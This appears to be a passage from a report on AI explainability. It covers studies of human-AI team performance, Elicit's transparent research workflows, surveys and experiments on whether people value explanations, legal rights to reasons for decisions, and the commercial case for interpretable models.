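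Other studies have found a similar gap between what people say about a system and what they do with it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports that explanations raise trust in some settings but not all. In a sleep-scoring study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), users rated transparent help as more useful than black-box help, but those ratings don't measure whether their scoring was more accurate.

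### Results across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine experiments with different tasks and scores. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

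Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because the experiments being compared also differed in other ways. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how tasks are divided between the person and the AI, and to how well each performs alone.

Relative ability mattered a great deal. When the person was better than the AI, the combination usually beat both, and when the AI was better, the person usually dragged it down. One team in the analysis had used the same experimental design for these two tasks:

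| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. If so, explanations are least likely to help people who are bad at the task, who need the most help. For example, someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one will also struggle to judge the AI's reasons for calling a review fake.

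In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people and AI together did better overall than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.35). This time, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

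The researchers call this finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways that improved results. The finding is also about how much AI helped people compared with working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help people do better than the AI would by itself. But explanations might plausibly be more useful with generative AI, because a chatbot's explanation, unlike a list of weights, often contains part of the work, such as the steps of a calculation, which the user can check or learn from.

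Results seem more favourable in medical imaging, where *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses with explainable AI and four found no change. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. But most of the studies of diagnosis compared accuracy before and after AI help, or used similar measures, so many of them could have the same problem as the EEG trial. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with AI help that included an explanation, but the prediction alone may have caused the increase. Counting favourable studies also gives a one-point gain the same weight as a ten-point gain.

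The school mathematics experiment by Kirchner and colleagues is the clearest case in which readability itself improved people's judgement. The judges saw only the written solutions, and a judge who finds a false step in a solution has good reason to doubt the answer. By contrast, someone using a model to price a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment can read that each bathroom adds $350,000 and check the model's sum, but the sum will be correct even though the price is wrong. She can recognise the error only if she already knows that hardly anyone would pay that much for a third bathroom.

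## Whether users and buyers choose transparent tools

Buyers may pay for a tool that people can understand because they want to make better decisions, check the tool's work quickly or satisfy a regulator. Elicit, an AI assistant that finds scientific papers and summarises their results, is a useful test case because its developers have argued for years that transparency makes it both safer and more valuable to customers.

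### Splitting research into checkable steps

Elicit began at Ought, a research lab that wanted AI to help with questions whose true answers may take decades to emerge, such as the long-term effects of a policy. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways to build such a system. Developers can supervise outcomes, adjusting the whole system until its final answers score well, or they can supervise the process, dividing the task into steps that make sense on their own and judging whether each step is right.

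Suppose a woman wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. Ought's process goes roughly like this:

1. Clarify the question, including which supplement and what benefit she hopes for.
2. Search for papers that might answer it.
3. For each paper, ask whether it studied people like her, whether it is a randomised trial or combines several, and whether its risk of bias is low enough.
4. Discard any paper that fails one of these tests.
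5. Summarise the remaining papers, or relax the question and search again if there are none.

If the answer is that supplements help, she can check step 3 and might find that every trial involved people with anaemia, which she doesn't have. A system trained only to produce answers that users like could give the same answer with no such step for her to inspect.

Elicit is transparent in a narrower sense than the interpretable models in earlier sections. A user can see how its steps fit together and which sources they used, but an opaque language model carries out each step.

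### The argument for an alignment windfall

A safety measure is an alignment tax if a company expects it to lower profits over roughly the next 3 to 12 months, and a windfall if the company expects it to raise them. The horizon is short because start-ups seldom plan much further ahead, so few would adopt a measure for a benefit ten years away.

Elicit's developers consider their method a windfall. Their customers stake their reputations on what they write, so an answer that merely sounds plausible is of little use to them. The argument has four premises:

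1. Users need to check the tool's results.
2. Transparency makes checking cheaper.
3. Users can recognise this when they choose a tool.
4. The gain is larger than any loss of capability.

For a user who checks everything, the average time spent on each claim is

c + e × r

where c is the time to check a claim, e is the share of claims that are wrong, and r is the time to put a wrong one right. Suppose an opaque tool is right 95 percent of the time and each claim takes 10 minutes to check. A transparent tool is right only 93 percent of the time, but it links each claim to its source, so checking takes 1 minute. If a correction takes 30 minutes, 100 claims take

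100 × 10 + 5 × 30 = 1,150 minutes with the opaque tool

100 × 1 + 7 × 30 = 310 minutes with the transparent one

These figures are invented, but they show how a less accurate tool can be the better purchase. Someone who never checks would not want it, because they would save no time and end up with seven errors instead of five.

### Checking Elicit's work

Elicit makes enough mistakes that a careful user has to check it. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025) compared data that Elicit and human reviewers had extracted from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit got 81.4 percent of 602 data points right and the humans got 86.7 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The company that sells Elicit reports that its system correctly keeps 94 percent of papers when choosing which ones belong in a review, and that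 the whole workflow takes 80 percent less time.

Transparency probably makes some of this checking easier. Elicit attaches a citation to each sentence it generates, so users can click through to the source. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, describes a small study in which researchers did extra checking when they could not tell where an answer had come from. But according to the wiki, the work of writing prompts and verifying results can cancel out the time saved.

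Citations don't show users which relevant papers a search missed. The wiki reports that Elicit's search results have contained a higher share of relevant papers than the searches behind published reviews, but that Elicit has missed more of the relevant papers. It also reports that repeating a search can give different results. For example, a user can check every sentence about six iron trials and still not learn that a seventh found no benefit.

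Most evidence on whether users recognise the advantage of transparent tools comes from sellers. Elicit lists transparency among its main selling points, alongside scale and accuracy, and claims more than 5 million researchers as users, but that figure isn't evidence of why they chose it. Its August 2026 announcement of a new product includes six customer stories. One customer relies on Elicit to trace claims to their sources, and another, a patent attorney, prefers its process of human review. The other four emphasise benefits such as speed and more precise answers.

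Competitors also promise transparency. In January 2026, the publisher Elsevier launched LeapSpace, a research assistant that shows the steps behind each answer and links to its sources. According to the press release, *LeapSpace goes live* (2026), only 22 percent of researchers trust existing AI tools. Elsevier evidently expects transparency to attract customers, but if every serious research tool offers it, customers will choose between them on other grounds.

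### What Elicit sells now

Ought itself had the most doubts about the last premise, that the gain exceeds any loss of capability. It conceded that a developer could almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together, after which the parts would no longer have separate meanings. This had already happened in image recognition and language processing. Ought thought that better process-based systems would reduce the pressure to train systems this way, and that AI could eventually divide up tasks by itself.

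Elicit has since moved in that direction. It first sold fixed workflows, such as a systematic review with the same stages each time, and advertised that users of its automated reports could edit every intermediate step. It still offers these workflows, but now also sells a Research Agent, which asks clarifying questions, writes its own plan and carries it out while the user watches. Elicit said fixed reviews were not enough for tasks such as comparing products across regulatory filings.

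The agent shows its steps, but its work is harder to check than a fixed workflow's. In a fixed workflow, an expert can approve the steps once and then check how well the system carried them out. With an agent, the user also has to judge whether each new plan was sensible. The agent can run up to ten sub-agents at once. Users can open each one's session, but few will want to read ten sessions to check one report.

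Elicit says its agent covers 76.7 percent of the key considerations in a set of drug-development decisions, compared with 68.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 Max, a general-purpose model. If that is right, Elicit's customers give up no capability on this kind of task. But Elicit designed both the test and the agent, and the agent differs from the general-purpose model in several ways besides its visible steps, so the comparison can't isolate how transparency affects capability.

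Elicit's pricing suggests that customers will pay for well-supported answers, a demand that overlaps with the demand for transparent ones. Users choose how much effort the agent spends, and the highest settings come only with the more expensive plans. Elicit says that its middle and top settings usually reach the same main conclusion. The top setting finds more contradictory evidence and more flaws in the studies, and Elicit recommends it for work that the user will have to defend to someone else.

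### What people say they want

In surveys, people broadly support understandable AI, but less so when it would be less accurate. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, people rated how important it was to be able to understand each of 20 kinds of AI, assuming it performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples in both countries gave an average of about 3.7. People cared more when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

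The researchers then gave people a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people leaned towards accuracy. They leaned slightly further when the stakes were high, which is also when they had rated explanations as most important.

The average answer leaned only slightly toward accuracy, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint when calculated from the published statistics. Many answers were therefore probably on the explainable side, which is surprising because an AI at that end of the slider would be useless. The slider also ran from perfect to worthless, a far more extreme choice than buyers face. On tables of data, an interpretable model typically loses a few points of accuracy or less, and the slider answers can't show whether people would accept that loss.

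Whether people prefer transparent tools depends on the setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanations as much or more. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose a system as if they were responsible for deploying it. These participants also favoured performance more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Telling them that they would have to justify their decisions made no difference, which gives some reason to doubt that accountability will create demand for transparency.

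In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most of the clinicians interviewed about AI that reads heart recordings did not need to know how it worked as long as it was very accurate. One said, "I actually want to know less, because we are overwhelmed with so many things."

But in a survey of dermatology patients, cited in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, explainability had 26.6 percent of the weight in patients' choices and accuracy had 20.6 percent. The survey method may explain part of the conflict. Such surveys infer the weights from choices between systems that differ in several ways, so the weight of each feature depends on how much the systems differ in it. If the options were 90 and 92 percent accurate, accuracy would get little weight even if patients cared about it a great deal.

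The best recent study of this type is *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). The researchers showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. They set each feature at random, so they could estimate how much it changed the chance that someone would choose a system.

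| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 points |

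An explanation therefore had a little under half the effect of a very large improvement in accuracy. By simple proportion, it mattered about as much as reducing wrongful rejections by 9 percentage points, though Wang and colleagues warn against converting one effect into the other this way. If buyers of loan or hiring software felt the same way, the accuracy gaps in earlier sections would rarely stop them from choosing a readable model.

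Applicants valued explanations about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. This fits poorly with Elicit's argument that transparency is valuable because it helps people catch errors. Job seekers may want an explanation partly because they think they are owed one, and a seller could satisfy that wish with an explanation that doesn't help anyone check for mistakes.

### Turning down an explanation

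All these choices were hypothetical, and in a survey, people can ask for an explanation that they would not read at work. Chan (2026) tested this with real money in *Preference for Explainable AI*. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get an interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80 percent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation when they could, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

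Participants' pay affected which information they chose to see. Some received a fixed 50-cent bonus, and others received $1 if the borrower repaid, according to a summary also titled *Preference for explainable AI*. The second group was more likely to look at the rating but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The explanation could reveal that the AI had penalised a borrower for race or sex, and participants who learned this were more likely to overrule the profitable recommendation. When the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

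People who stood to lose money by acting on the explanation avoided it. A bank's staff could be in the same position, and if the bank bought an interpretable model, they might prefer not to look inside it.

In a second experiment, which removed the question of fairness, people still undervalued explanations. The AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate.

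This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the rating if the gap had caused it and take it seriously if something else had. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when the researchers took them through the reasoning. This counts against the third premise of the windfall argument, because a transparent tool is most useful to people who can combine it with their own knowledge, and these participants did not see that on their own.

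Other evidence on behaviour is limited. *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) found that 240 people in an experiment were no more willing to share personal data with a transparent AI than with an opaque one. In the sleep-scoring study from the previous section, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, eight professionals rated their enjoyment of the transparent tool at 9.0 and of the opaque one at 7.0, and none of them wanted only brief explanations. Professionals who use a tool all day may value transparency more than people who use it once, but eight is a very small group.

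### Laws that require reasons

Employers and banks usually choose the systems used to evaluate job applicants and borrowers. They may have little reason to pay for explanations that mainly benefit the people being evaluated, although laws can create demand for them.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rule, Regulation B, have for decades required lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, either automatically or on request. Saying that an applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the reasons, for example by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed.

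The applicant from the start of this report scored 20 points on her bank's card and needed 30. The averages here are invented:

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −20 | −12 | −8 |
| Debts | −15 | −8 | −7 |
| Age of oldest account | +5 | +2 | +3 |

The bank would cite a loan applicant's late payments and debts, but it would not have to tell her how either one affected her score or what she could change to get the loan.

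The rule does not require an interpretable model, so a bank can use a neural network and estimate the reasons for its decisions with a post hoc method such as SHAP. But the stated reasons must be the ones that actually affected the decision, and such methods can be misleading, so the bank takes on a legal risk that it could avoid with a scorecard.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to process her data.

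Handing over a complex formula would not satisfy this duty, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might. A bank could do that with an opaque model by rerunning it with changed data, as in the earlier example of an applicant with $1,000 less debt. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. The ruling therefore makes it harder for companies to withhold explanations as trade secrets, but it still allows them to use opaque models.

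Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on listed high-risk systems, including many used for credit and hiring, and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It applies even when a human makes the final decision. Article 86 too requires an explanation but not an interpretable model.

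Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring. The proposal left Article 86's date unchanged but postponed the section that defines high-risk systems. Such a delay would leave it open to dispute whether a refused applicant could use Article 86 in the meantime.

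### Companies selling and using interpretability

Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B to predict through named concepts, is trying to sell interpretability directly. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced the company's Clarity platform in June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview. Clarity looks like an ordinary chatbot, with added controls for viewing and steering the model's concepts and for finding similar training passages.

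In one demonstration, the model described a computer scientist as a man. Suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral, and Plant and Guo concluded that users could be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. The demonstration doesn't support this seller's claim, because a model that drops gendered words from a description might still rank a woman's application below a man's. The announcement invites companies to become partners but names no customers, so it shows only that Guide Labs expects demand.

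Banks have a more obvious need. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) introduces a podcast in which two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. This suggests interest inside a large bank. But this kind of monitoring lets a bank keep using opaque models, so it creates demand for tools and expertise, not necessarily for models that are interpretable by design.

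Some users of reasoning models already choose transparency for practical reasons. A visible chain of thought can show that the model has misunderstood an instruction, which the user can then reword. In early 2025, one software developer was using OpenAI's o3-mini, which hid its reasoning and kept failing at one part of a task. The developer tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read its reasoning, and saw that it succeeded only when it had enough room to write out every step. The developer switched to Claude for that task because it was easier to prompt well, not because it seemed more intelligent.

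Readable reasoning made the model more capable in practice for this developer, though the difference wouldn't have shown up on any benchmark. The reasoning didn't have to be perfectly faithful, since the developer could test each guess by changing the prompt. It is hard to know how common such users are. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has little reason to read its reasoning, and AI companies may focus more on the many casual users than on people who debug prompts for a living.

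Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a broader commercial case in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, though he argues mainly from safety. He says companies avoid AI in some high-stakes financial work because they can't set limits on its mistakes. He also says Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries that need to explain their decisions, and tells competitors to invest in it if they don't want that to happen. Amodei is stating an intention here, and he has a product to sell.

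Amodei also says that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessments. Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons but lets them choose the model, so the claim is too strong if it means that American law bans opaque models. It is more plausible as a description of lenders' behavior, since a cautious legal department may reject a model whose reasons it can't verify.

### Would a less efficient model still sell?

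Some interpretability researchers expect a completely interpretable model to support an industry worth billions of dollars even if it were ten times less efficient. Their argument is strongest for specialised models. Networks that analyse medical images often have only 10 to 150 million weights, far fewer than a leading chatbot. If training one costs $20,000, a tenfold increase adds $180,000, which a company could recover from a few hospital contracts. The same increase adds $900 million for a model that costs $100 million to train.

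A drug company searching for Alzheimer's biomarkers might also be willing to pay ten times as much to learn which biological signal a model has found. Once a better product exists, regulators can require it. For example, the American College of Radiology began accrediting mammography clinics voluntarily in 1987, and Congress made accreditation compulsory five years later.

No one has been able to test the prediction, because nobody sells a completely interpretable model of this kind. The weight-sparse language models described earlier need at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones, and researchers can explain only some of their behaviour. Prima Mente, the company behind the Alzheimer's work, got a useful answer by having researchers study its existing opaque model. Many buyers may find a partial explanation enough, and it would be much cheaper than a completely interpretable model.

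AI companies' spending on interpretability is not good evidence of demand either. Some people who work on AI safety doubt that the companies fund this research mainly because they expect to sell it. The research may also help them recruit and keep employees who care about safety, improve their public image, or prepare for regulation. Others suggest it teaches young researchers engineering skills that the companies can later use elsewhere, though colleagues have disputed that this is a reason for the funding. If these motives dominate, the research could continue for years without any customer paying for it.

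The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026), raises a different problem. He writes that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they can apply in their heads, whereas a black box that produces mysterious results is easy to sell. For example, any court can use the free rules that match COMPAS indefinitely after reading them once, which leaves little for a company to charge for.

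This problem affects sellers and doesn't show that buyers dislike readable models. A company can still charge for collecting data, updating a model or taking legal responsibility for it. FICO has built a large business on scores from a fairly simple kind of model, though it keeps the exact formula secret. Kayser-Bril proposes that lawmakers require interpretable models wherever they perform as well as black boxes. None of the explanation laws described above requires this.
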